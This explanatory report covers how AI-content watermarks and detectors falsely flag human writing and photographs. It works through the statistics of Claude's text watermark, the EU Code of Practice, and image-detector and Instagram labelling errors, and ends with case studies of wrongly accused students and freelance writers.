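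Checking one text against several companies' keys has a similar effect. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows mathematically that the upper limit on false detections rises with the number of keys and falls as the text gets longer. With ten keys, each with a 1% false-positive rate, an honest author has nearly a 10% chance of matching at least one. If each key's rate is 1 in 13,500, the chance is about 1 in 1,350.

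### When the odds are worse than they look

The calculation treats every 0 or 1 as a separate coin toss. Repeated phrases break that assumption, because the same key and the same preceding words always give the same result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use "Barack Obama" as their example. If the key makes "Obama" green after "Barack", every mention of the full name adds another green word, so a human-written biography of Obama could contain enough green words to be flagged.

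For example, a form that prints the same 150-token declaration on both pages has 300 tokens but only 150 tokens' worth of independent tosses. If the average is 0.52, a checker that counts both copies will report odds of 1 in 13,500. Counting the declaration once raises the standard deviation to 0.0075 and lowers the z-score to 2.7, which gives the true odds of about 1 in 270.

People repeat themselves in good prose too. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from *The Great Gatsby*, *Moby-Dick* and Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, where Antony repeats phrases of seven and nine tokens about Caesar's ambition and Brutus's honour. With SynthID-Text's four-token window, repeating a nine-token phrase duplicates the results for its last five tokens. A few such repetitions hardly matter in a long essay, but they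 matter more in the kinds of text that Blopig lists, such as tables, citation lists and the stock paragraphs in scientific methods sections.

The remedy is to count each repeated stretch of text only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the uncorrected test flagged slightly more unmarked text than calculated, and that ignoring repeats fixed the problem. In large-scale experiments, *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the thresholds used in earlier work produced far more false positives than expected at the strict settings where accuracy matters most. Cai and colleagues later proved that discarding repeats is the best possible rule for Aaronson's scheme.

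With that correction, the calculated odds can be reliable. In Meta's *TextSeal* paper, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran their checker on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The share it flagged never exceeded the calculated rate.

Other schemes have done less well. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a watermark that carries a hidden message as well as a yes-or-no signal. On 6,791 answers written by people, its false-positive rate was above the theoretical limit in seven of eight settings. The rate stayed under the 1% target at the loosest settings, but at a stricter one, three of four versions went above 1 in 10,000. The second result is weak evidence because a single wrong flag in a sample that small puts the rate above 1 in 10,000. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) reports false-positive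 rates of 0.2% and 0.7% for its own method, or two and seven wrong flags in 1,000 human texts of 200 tokens.

None of these tests covers Claude. Anthropic's support page and its explanation of the watermark give neither a false-positive rate nor a threshold. Blopig asks whether Anthropic removes repeats and what the error rate is on scientific papers.

The kind of number a checker reports also matters. Anthropic writes that a key holder can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude", which is a different quantity from the 1 in 13,500 above. Google's researchers describe a checker that is trained on sample texts to estimate such a probability. Sander and colleagues declined to use it in their comparison because its false-positive rate has no guaranteed limit and its results depend on the training texts. An author accused on the basis of a "97% likely to be Claude" result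 can reasonably ask what sort of writing the checker was trained on.

### When Claude edited or translated the work

Most people who are surprised by a watermark will probably have used Claude a little. Whether a checker detects the watermark depends on how many of the words Claude chose and how long the text is.

Suppose Claude chose every word of the 300-token text with the average of 0.52. If it had supplied only 5% of the words and the author the rest, the excess over a half would shrink in proportion, from 0.02 to 0.001. The z-score would be 0.19, and 42% of texts by people score at least that high. This table extends the calculation to other shares and to a 3,000-token essay. The last two columns give the chance that a text written entirely by a person would score as high:

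| Share of tokens Claude chose | Average score | Chance, 300 tokens | Chance, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.520 | 1 in 13,500 | effectively nil |
| 50% | 0.510 | 1 in 35 | 1 in a billion |
| 20% | 0.504 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 120 |
| 5% | 0.501 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 4 |

If Claude chose only 5% of the words, a text would need about 120,000 tokens, the length of a novel, to reach the same score as the short text that Claude wrote entirely. This supports Anthropic's statement that a few grammar corrections may be too little to detect. A student who asks Claude to "tighten up" a long essay is more likely to be flagged, because Claude may then choose a fifth or a half of the words.

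The table assumes that Claude's words are spread evenly through the text and that the checker averages over the whole document. A single pasted block is easier to find if the checker searches passage by passage. Sander and colleagues hid 400 marked tokens inside ordinary Wikipedia text. Averaging over the whole document failed to detect them once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. A passage-by-passage search, corrected for the extra tests, still found them in a document of 12,000 tokens, where they made up 3.3% of the text. So an author who wrote a long report and let Claude draft one section could have the whole report flagged, unless the result shows where the marked words are.

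A high score doesn't show how much of a text Claude wrote. A 3,000-token essay in which Claude chose about a third of the words gets the same z-score as the 300-token text that it wrote alone. The average doesn't show this either, because factual prose leaves Claude few choices, so a factual essay written entirely by Claude may have the same average as a lively one that Claude half rewrote. This is why Anthropic states that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

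Translation is the extreme case, since Claude chooses all the words even though the author may have had all the ideas. Blopig observes that researchers who don't write English easily have the best reason to use Claude, and will therefore produce the most strongly marked papers. In *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026), Earp and three co-authors argue that even a perfect check for AI-influenced text might be a poor guide to how much intellectual work a person did. That seems right for a translated paper but is less persuasive for a writing course, where the intellectual work is choosing the words.

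Anthropic also says that the mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so a match can't show that the named author used Claude. In a dispute like Mia Ballard's, a watermark on the published text might confirm that somebody had run it through Claude, but it couldn't show whether that was the novelist or her editor.

The mark could appear in text that Claude never touched. When Sander and colleagues trained a second model on the marked output of a first, the second model's writing carried a detectable trace of the mark. According to Blopig, the same could happen to models that learn from Claude's text on the web, though nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. If it is strong enough, someone who openly used another company's AI to translate a paper could be accused of using Claude.

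### Forged marks

Dathathri and colleagues list forgery, which researchers call spoofing, as a known limitation of watermarks like SynthID-Text. The successful forgeries that NIST describes came from laboratory experiments. They show that a match isn't absolute proof that a particular company's AI wrote the words, but they give little evidence of how often people try to forge watermarks outside a laboratory.

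Forging a watermark on a finished essay is harder than forging one on new text. The mark is in the choice of words, so adding it means changing some of them. An author who kept the original can compare the two versions to show that somebody else altered the essay. This makes a planted mark easier to expose in text than in a picture, where adding a label can leave the image looking the same.

Much of the protection depends on secrecy. Anyone with the key could write marked text at will, and a public checker would let a forger test each attempt. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their checkers and keys for such reasons.

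### What the EU's rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark their output, and the marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, turns these requirements into detailed commitments for the companies that sign it.

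For images and files, the Code usually asks for both a signed label and a hidden watermark. For plain text, a watermark alone is enough, and signatories must add one only if the text is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The Code says the watermark may be less reliable in ordinary prose than in very long texts. An accusation that Claude wrote a single paragraph is therefore likely to rest on weak evidence or none.

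Signatories must normally offer the public a free way to check for their marks, but the Code lets them restrict checks of plain text to verified experts, on the ground that these checks "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, universities and civil society organisations count as experts if they have a legitimate need. People accused of using AI aren't on the list. The restriction is meant to end once more reliable methods become standard.

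This arrangement is a sensible way to stop amateurs from misreading a weak result, and it makes forgery harder. It puts accused students at a disadvantage, but the drafters' reason for it helps them, because the drafters have officially acknowledged that these results can mislead.

Whoever runs a check can ask for the result as a signed file. The file must contain at least a timestamp, the name or address of the checking tool, and a hash of the text, which is a short code that changes if any character changes. An author can compute the hash of the version they submitted and compare it with the one in the file. A mismatch means the texts were not identical, though the difference may be only a stray space. The file doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the false-positive rate. Companies may add details such as how much of the text is AI-made and where.

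Signatories also have to measure their error rates before release and regularly afterwards, using texts of different lengths and subjects, including some that their own AI didn't make. They have to test whether their marks resist copying and other attacks that could misrepresent where a text came from. The Code calls for "low error rates" but sets no maximum. Regulators can demand the documentation, so a false positive rate may well exist for Claude, even though an accused student can't look it up.

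The Code expresses more doubt about detectors that work without marks, like the ones universities buy. It says that such "forensic detection" methods were not mature enough at the time of publication to meet the Act's quality requirements. An author flagged by Pangram or Turnitin can fairly quote that, but the judgement is about what AI companies may rely on to meet a legal duty, and the Code cites no error rates for those products. The test results in the previous section are better evidence of how often these detectors are wrong.

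By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark checks work together, for example by sending each query to the right company's checker or by building a shared one. This should spare people from testing a text with one tool after another. A shared service that tries every company's key on each text will need stricter thresholds, for the reason given above.

### What an accused author can get today

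As of early December 2026, Anthropic's text checker is not open to the public, though people can request access through a form and Anthropic plans to widen availability. The free Claude Content Checker reads only the signed labels on files, so it can't check copied text.

In practice, the author has to get the evidence from the accuser. If a university used Anthropic's checker, the student can ask for the signed result, the exact text tested and the score. The student can also ask what threshold the university applied, how often the checker flags human writing of that kind and length, and whether it counted repeated phrases more than once. If nobody can answer these questions, the odds quoted in the accusation are only an assumption.

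The university can also run the check on earlier drafts. If the first draft has no mark and the final version has a strong one, Claude was probably first used for editing or translation, which would support an author who says so. Anthropic began watermarking text in August 2026, so a match on an essay that provably existed before then can only be a coincidence.

Anthropic says that its watermark key can't confirm that a person wrote a text, so a student who persuades the university to run the check and gets no match has shown only that this key found no watermark. Lattimore's checking procedure has just two possible answers, "watermarked" and "unknown", and "unknown" covers text written by people, text from other companies' AI, short passages and text that somebody has heavily rewritten. Anthropic's list of supported models now runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, but six of the older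 ones may not mark text reliably if the user changes the settings that control how random the output is.

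## How do real photographs and hand-made pictures get labelled as AI?

A genuine picture can get an AI label from a detector, from a watermark in its pixels, or from a platform that reads the signed data in its file. Detectors mostly mislabel a picture because of how it looks. Watermarks and file data more often lead to a label because the photographer or illustrator used an AI tool at some point, sometimes only to remove a speck of dust.

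### Detectors that judge the pixels

Most image detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of real and AI-made pictures. Others, such as DIRE, use an image generator instead. DIRE uses a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing random noise. It runs a picture forwards and backwards through the model and measures how much the picture changes. If the picture changes very little, the model could probably have made it.

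An early test of such tools on art came from the University of Chicago. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, including watercolour, anime and photography. They used software to caption some of the works and gave the captions to five image generators, which produced 350 AI pictures. Then they tested both software and people on the collection:

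| Who or what judged | Human art called AI | AI pictures called human |
|---|---|---|
| Hive (commercial detector) | 0% | 3.2% |
| Optic (commercial detector) | 24.5% | 1.2% |
| Illuminarty (commercial detector) | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| DE-FAKE (research detector) | 41.8% | 56.0% |
| 13 artists experienced at spotting AI | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| 177 members of the public | 40.8% | 40.8% |

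One version of the detector DIRE flagged 99% of the human art as AI-made. It was trained on photographs of bedrooms, faces and everyday objects, and Ha and colleagues attribute the errors to the lack of art in that training data. Hive flagged none of the 280 human works, but with a sample that size its true false positive rate could still be about 1%.

Many artists run their pictures through Glaze, a tool that makes faint changes to stop AI models from imitating their style. Glaze raised the false-positive rates of two AI-image detectors, Hive (from zero to 3.2%) and Optic (from 24.5% to 33.6%), but lowered that of a third, Illuminarty. Artists who use Glaze may therefore be slightly more likely to be accused of using AI.

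How often real photographs are flagged as AI depends on both the detector and the photographs. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on real photographs from eight collections. The average false-positive rate was 3.9% for the best detector, OmniAID, and 42.1% for the worst, Effort. Effort flagged 14% of the photographs in one collection and 98% in another, and the rate for another detector, CO-SPY, ranged from 2.5% to 43%. Photographers can therefore learn little from a detector's average rate about the risk to their own pictures.

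Much of the variation in how often detectors wrongly flag real photographs comes from their training examples. *SSAFE* (2026) compares the results of training a detector on four different sets of examples. The real test photographs came from recent smartphones and from stock sites such as Pexels. After training on one set of 50,000 examples, the detector wrongly flagged 70% of the real photographs, but with another set of the same size it flagged 3%. The team's own set of 10,000 gave the lowest rate, 1.7%, though the team had also built the test.

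Published accuracy figures can also be too optimistic. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that one widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on pictures found online, and that every method tested produced false alarms on degraded real photographs. Online photographs have often lost quality through repeated compression and resizing. The co-founder of ScamAI, a detection company, told NewsGuard that tools generally need high resolution to recognise a real image.

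Improvements in image generators make the problem worse. *REALIS* (2026) measures detectors by the chance that they give a random AI picture a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Off-the-shelf detectors averaged 0.72 on easier AI pictures and 0.54 on harder ones. The real photographs were the same in both cases, so the drop came from the AI pictures. At 0.54, any threshold low enough to catch most of the AI pictures would also flag a large share of the real ones.

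### Genuine news pictures

Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 authentic images of the 2026 Iran war, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the New York Times, through five commercial tools. ScamAI labelled six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, for a total of ten wrong verdicts out of 75. The sample is small, so a tool that correctly clears all 15 images could still have a false-positive rate of 18%. Sightengine had no false positives, but it caught only five of 15 photographs that had been altered with AI to change their meaning.

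The researchers also asked chatbots to improve the lighting in each photograph and blur unnecessary parts of the background. Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% of these retouched versions, ZeroGPT 80%, AI or Not 87% and ScamAI 93%. The companies disagree about what to detect. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for images that AI generated or heavily edited, whereas ScamAI's co-founder said an AI filter on a real image is enough for a flag. The kind of edit seems to matter too. In the Chicago study, 70 human works that an AI tool had only enlarged and sharpened were flagged about as often as untouched ones.

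In the best-documented case from the war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users ran it through Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and presented the result as proof that he was dead. Other images and videos from the same place confirmed that the video was authentic. According to Blachez and colleagues, someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

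### When people do the judging

Hand-made pictures can be labelled as AI without any detection software, as happened to the Vietnam-based illustrator Ben Moran. In December 2022, Moran posted a digital painting called *A Muse in Warzone* on r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. Moderators removed it and banned Moran under the forum's rule against AI art. Artnet News reported that the picture was a book cover commission, which Moran had reworked in Photoshop from an earlier draft. Moran offered to send the layered Photoshop file. According to Futurism, a moderator replied "I don't believe you" and said the design was so obviously AI-prompted that it wouldn't matter if Moran had painted it. Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art* reports that the moderator also told Moran to "find a different style".

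The moderator's reply turned a rule about how artists work into a rule about style. Evidence of how the picture was made could not help Moran, because the moderator had already said that this did not matter.

The Chicago results suggest that even skilled judges often make such mistakes. The 13 experts mistook about one in five human works for AI. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of line with the latch. The experts took this for an AI error, but the artist had been careless. Less experienced artists make more of these slips, so they may be the most likely to be accused.

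Ha and colleagues recommend combining detection software with human experts, which was more accurate than either alone on Glazed pictures. On ordinary pictures, however, adding an expert to the Hive detector and letting the more confident of the two decide raised the share of human art wrongly called AI from zero to 8.1%.

Ordinary viewers are even worse judges. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort deliberately difficult portraits into real photographs and Midjourney images. They were right 54% of the time, and trying again hardly helped. A stranger's opinion that a picture "looks AI" is therefore very weak evidence.

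### Watermarks on edited photographs

*SynthID-Image* describes Google's image watermark. A program called an encoder adds an invisible pattern to the pixels after the AI has finished the picture, and a matching decoder looks for that pattern. Because marking is a separate step, Google can use it with any image generator. Google also marks pictures that its AI tools have only edited. If a photographer asks such a tool to brighten a face, the new file can carry the watermark even though the scene, the person and the framing are real.

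Google told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that a watermark doesn't show whether AI made a new image or modified an existing one (*A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*).

Software can also report the result wrongly. In *Warning*, an article for the site Lead Stories, the fact-checker Schenk (2026) tested Google's chatbot Gemini with a phone photograph of himself and a picture of a robot that Gemini had created. He uploaded both to the same Gemini chat, asking each time whether the file had a SynthID watermark. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. If the robot came first, Gemini reported a watermark in the real photograph, and if the photograph came first, it missed the watermark in the robot picture. The same thing happened with videos. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and Schenk's own tests seemed to confirm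 this.

In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored photograph that showed an activist crying. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about it several times, Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools in the image, but in the third test it said that Google's AI had not made the picture. Because the photograph was doctored, this wasn't a false positive, but the inconsistency shows why a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer is poor evidence.

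In a more serious complaint in October, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", and this caution is fair because a politician may not know what an assistant did to a photograph before it was posted. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that it took the complaint seriously. This is one of the few cases in which people's own word led a company to re-examine its checker.

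Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, and it also detects watermarks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). An accused photographer can now run the same test as the accuser, on both the published picture and the original, whereas a student still can't use Anthropic's text checker.

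### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Photographers' largest dispute over an AI label began in May 2024, when Meta started labelling pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI". Meta relied mainly on users' disclosures and on signals that editing programs write into files, such as Content Credentials. Within weeks, photographers were reporting the label on real pictures. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower that was labelled after the photographer altered a speck of dust in Photoshop.

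PetaPixel then tested what triggered the label. Removing a speck with Generative Fill, Photoshop's AI tool, produced "Made with AI" on Instagram. Removing it with the older Spot Healing Brush or Content-Aware Fill could give exactly the same picture without the label, according to PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). When PetaPixel copied the AI-edited picture into a new Photoshop document and saved it again, Instagram no longer flagged it. Instagram evidently relied on the file's metadata rather than its pixels.

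Some photographers may have used AI without knowing it. DIYPhotography's *Instagram is now labeling real photos as “Made with AI”* described a portrait of a man on Coney Island that got the label although the photographer said nothing about it was artificial. Another photographer suggested that the crop tool might be responsible, because it can fill in a small missing corner after someone straightens a picture. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, got the label on a basketball picture he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He too suspected Adobe's cropping tool, according to a Verge report that APH Networks reposted in *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. Nobody confirmed either explanation.

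TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* quotes Instagram's defence that it was "just respecting the file's mark". This reasonably explains where the error arose. The file recorded that someone had used an AI tool, and Meta turned this into a claim that AI had made the picture.

In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that the same pictures still got the label. Few people seem to have read the explanation. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) counts over a trillion views of the label on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024 and about 60 million clicks or other actions, roughly one for every 17,000 views.

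Instagram announced another change that September. According to its help page, Meta now shows "AI info" on a post if the file's signals indicate that AI created the picture, and puts the information in the post's options menu if they indicate only that AI modified it. This would have spared most of the photographers who complained in 2024 the visible label, provided that their editing programs recorded the difference correctly.

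In September 2026 users complained that Instagram was still putting an "AI Content" label on photographs after they had removed the background with the design program Canva, while leaving AI-generated pictures unlabelled. The cause is unclear, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. Indicator's auditor posted more than 200 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms labelled them inconsistently. A photographer therefore can't use a missing label as evidence that a picture is genuine.

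Being labelled as AI now matters more to creators because Meta announced on 2 December 2026 that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators had not labelled. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that images with minimal edits won't need a label. Creators who think Meta has made a mistake can request a review.

### How a true label can mislead

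Retouching one speck with AI was enough to get a whole photograph labelled "Made with AI", whereas a few grammar corrections may leave no detectable watermark in a text. The label can be true, because AI changed some of the pixels, and still mislead viewers into thinking that no photographer took the picture.

As with writing, "I took this photograph" doesn't contradict such a label. The photographer needs to say which tool changed which part of the picture. Comparing the published version with the untouched camera file can then confirm that account.

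The Scottish National Party gave a less complete answer about a picture its leader, John Swinney, had shared from a press event in Edinburgh. The billboard in the background was brighter than in news agency photographs of the same scene, and some of the writing on the signs was garbled. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* reports that, when asked whether it had used AI, the party said it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". The agency photographs support the claim that the event took place, but the party did not say whether it had used AI on the billboard.

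## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

A student who is wrongly flagged can lose marks, wait months for a decision or spend thousands of pounds, and a freelance writer can lose most of their income. Fear of being flagged also changes how people write, including many who have never been accused. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who interviewed the accused, so it is a better guide to what can happen than to how often it does.

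Few accused people can strictly prove that a flag is wrong, because that would take something like a dated copy from before the AI system existed. More often the teacher, university or client withdraws the accusation, or the two sides keep disagreeing. Some authors admit that they used AI.

### Students

In autumn 2025, teachers accused Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a Maryland high school, of using AI on three assignments. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* reports that the evidence for one accusation was a screenshot from a detector that put the probability of AI use at 30.76%. The assignment included a description of the music she listens to. Ostovitz denied using AI in a message on the school's online platform and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't reply and lowered her grade. When Ostovitz's mother met with the teacher in mid-November,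 the teacher said they had never seen the message. After the meeting, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI and withdrew the accusation. NPR doesn't report what happened with the other two.

The 30.76% score was weak evidence. If it was the probability that AI wrote the piece, the detector rated the piece as more likely human-written. GPTZero's founder told NPR that a score below 50% from his tool means the same, but NPR doesn't name the tool that Ostovitz's teacher used. The school district advises staff not to rely on detectors and doesn't pay for one.

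In Times Higher Education, the barrister Daniel Sokol described defending Emily, a first-year student at a London university. Turnitin's tool had attributed 64% of her 1,300-word essay on a Pedro Almodóvar film to AI. The markers gave her zero, limited any reassessment to a bare pass and told her that the offence was on her record. Sokol objected that the university had found her guilty without hearing her. The department replied that the penalty would apply only if she did not contest the allegation. It couldn't supply Turnitin's full AI report and sent only screenshots of part of the essay. The students' union had already refused to help because the case had not reached the appeal stage.

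Emily submitted a statement, her notes and a 15-page report by a forensic linguist who had compared the essay with her other writing. A few days later the committee dropped the allegation and confirmed that her record was clean, but some disputes, such as Newby v. Adelphi in New York, go on to court. Emily's parents, who had limited means, had spent about £2,500 at a reduced rate, and Sokol puts the usual cost at over £4,000 if a case goes to a hearing. He represents students for a living, and outsiders can't check his account because he doesn't name the university. But his point that students who can afford help are likely to do better is fair, because few first-year students could pay for an expert report.

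Australian Catholic University took six months to clear Madeleine, a nursing student, of using AI to cheat. Her transcript meanwhile read "results withheld". She was applying for graduate posts and believes the incomplete transcript was part of the reason she didn't get one (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). A paramedic student there, who was also eventually cleared, produced dozens of pages of evidence against a report that rated 84% of an essay as AI-written. The university's integrity officers had asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice it says it has ended. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025 and says it regrets the effect on some students.

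Some accusations are withdrawn with conditions. Moira Olmsted, an autistic student training to be a teacher at Central Methodist University in the US, received a zero for a reading summary in 2023. Davalos and Yin (2024) report in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* that she explained that she writes in a formulaic way, and the university changed her grade. However, her teacher would treat another flag as plagiarism, and a writer whose style has set off a detector once is probably more likely than most to set it off again. At LaGuardia Community College in New York, an instructor cleared a student but warned them about using the writing assistant Grammarly and a thesaurus, according to Muhlbauer in *Writing Under Surveillance*.

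Other cases remain disputed. Ken Sahib, a multilingual student at Berkeley College in New York, got a zero, and when he asked why, his teacher wrote that every tool had given the same result. He eventually passed the course but says that he and the teacher barely spoke afterwards. Marley Stevens says that the University of North Georgia put her on probation for a year after a hearing found that she had cheated. She insists that she used only Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar checks. Businessweek found that such checks barely change a detector's score, but that using Grammarly to "improve" an essay can change its result from 100% human to 100% AI. These tests don't settle whether Stevens is right, partly because Turnitin, whose tool flagged her, declined to let Businessweek test it.

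### Freelance writers

A freelance writer usually has no panel to appeal to, and a client can stop sending work. Kimberly Gasuras, an Ohio news reporter with 24 years' experience, wrote articles for companies through a platform called WritersAccess. In 2023 the platform warned her that Originality.ai had flagged her work. She denied using AI, got no answer, and began checking her drafts with other detectors. A few months later WritersAccess suspended her for "excessive use of AI". Germain originally reported the case in *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*. WritersAccess didn't respond to Germain, so the case remains disputed.

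Germain also interviewed a copywriter he calls Mark. A client of three years told Mark that his latest article had scored a 95% likelihood of being AI-made. Mark sent the Google Doc he had drafted it in, with timestamps showing his progress. This did not persuade the client, and Mark lost 90% of his income and took maintenance work at a local store.

*How AI detectors are destroying livelihoods*, a blog post by Authory, a company that serves writers, describes the very similar case of "Michael Berben", also a pseudonym. Both men had a 95% score, a Google Docs history and a client who provided most of their income, so they may be the same person. Berben's client also scanned his earlier articles, which scored between 65% and 95%, although he had written many of them before ChatGPT was widely available. If this is accurate, those articles come closer than anything else in these cases to proving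 a flag false. But Authory gives only Berben's side and publishes neither the articles nor their dates.

Originality.ai's chief executive, Jon Gillham, told Germain that his tool suits professional writers better than students because professionals write more, which gives the algorithm more chances to get it right. Berben's experience suggests otherwise, since more scans only produced more high scores. If a detector misclassifies a person's style, its errors will tend to repeat across articles.

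Version histories may have failed to persuade these clients because authorship wasn't their main worry. Berben's client feared that Google would rank AI content lower in its search results, and Originality.ai advertised itself as a way to "future proof" a website against this. Google told Germain that it doesn't penalise sites simply for using AI content. But a client who believes that it does has reason to drop any article that scores as AI-made, even if the writer is honest. Several writers also had to argue with clients who misread the scores. A score of "30% AI" from Originality.ai measured the tool's confidence.

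### Opinion writers and newsletters

Writers for newspapers face a more public kind of accusation. Researchers at the University of Maryland, working with four Pangram employees, scanned American newspapers and listed three *Wall Street Journal* op-eds as AI-generated. James Taranto of the *Journal* put the articles through Pangram again and asked the writers about them. Requarth quotes his results:

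| Writer | Label in the researchers' database | Taranto's scan | Writer's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its text into drafts | Disputed |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human | Uses no AI, but shows drafts to friends | Disputed |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text, but has stopped | Partly admitted |

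Such inconsistent results are a good reason not to publish a verdict about a named writer based on one scan. Taranto concluded that they discredit any accusation based on Pangram, but that goes too far. Outside tests have found the tool accurate on text that is entirely AI-made, as Requarth later accepted, and Pangram may have updated it between the two scans. The study's lead author told Taranto that the researchers "do not accuse anyone of using AI", yet she had invited people on social media to search the database for "AI slop". Requarth doesn't report that any of the three lost work, so the known harm is to their reputations.

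Some flagged columns were AI-written. In August 2026 the economist Claudia Sahm ran a *Journal* column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller through Pangram, which labelled all of it as AI. Fast Company Middle East reports that Druckenmiller readily admitted using AI and did not apologise.

That month *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Pangram had rated ten of 310 guest columns in three leading newspapers as at least 80% AI, and 40 more as partly AI. The ten ratings are probably nearly all correct. Isley and colleagues' admissions essays suggest that Pangram gives an "AI" verdict to at most one human text in 1,000, and at that rate 310 human columns would produce less than one such error on average. The partial verdicts are less certain, because at the rate of wrong partial verdicts in those essays, four to nine of 310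 human columns would be labelled partly AI. That rate may be lower for professional authors than for applicants.

Since July 2026, readers of the newsletter platform Substack have been able to scan posts with the AI detector Pangram. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes a critic who called the result "guilty until proven human". Substack told 404 Media, in *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*, that the tools aren't meant to penalise AI-assisted writing and don't affect how readers find posts. Even so, a reader who sees an "AI" verdict may unsubscribe.

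### Writing to avoid a flag

Ostovitz now runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which takes about half an hour each time. Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student in San Diego, told Davalos and Yin that he spends most of his time on an assignment rewording it to avoid a false flag, and that he thinks the changes make it worse. Muhlbauer reports that a student at Hunter College in New York worried that revising a long paper to pass a detector would make the writing less mature. Search Engine Journal describes professional writers who doubt work they know is good because a tool might flag it as something that "looks AI".

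Some students now record themselves writing. Olmsted filmed her laptop screen and worked in Google Docs to keep a record of her changes. Others pay for "humanizer" services, AI tools that rewrite a text to get it past detectors. An honest student who does this has then used AI, and will find it much harder to deny if asked.

Many more people worry about false accusations than report having faced one. Half of American students worry about it, according to RAND, a research organisation, and K-12 Dive reports that 63% of pupils in grades 6 to 12 do, based on another survey. In Britain, *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that three-quarters of students who use AI feel stressed that a detector will wrongly flag their work. A company that sells student support commissioned that poll, and some of those students may have had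 reason to fear a correct flag. Women worry more than men, according to the UK surveys cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026).

Of the 1,054 British undergraduates questioned for HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), 42% said that fear of an accusation put them off using AI, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026). Some students who don't use AI are afraid too. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* quotes one who worries constantly about detectors despite never having used AI. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) also found this anxiety on Reddit among pupils who had not been accused. Negative emotion was 19 percentage points more common in students' posts about detectors than in their other posts.

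### Who attracts suspicion

People who write in a second language can attract suspicion for opposite reasons. Zi Shi, a high-school student in Ohio whose first language is Mandarin, told NPR that his limited vocabulary makes him repeat words, which can look like AI. GPTZero had flagged one of his assignments. He says he wrote it himself and used Grammarly only to clean it up, so the dispute is partly about what counts as using AI. The LaGuardia instructor complained that a paper was too polished to match the student's spoken English.

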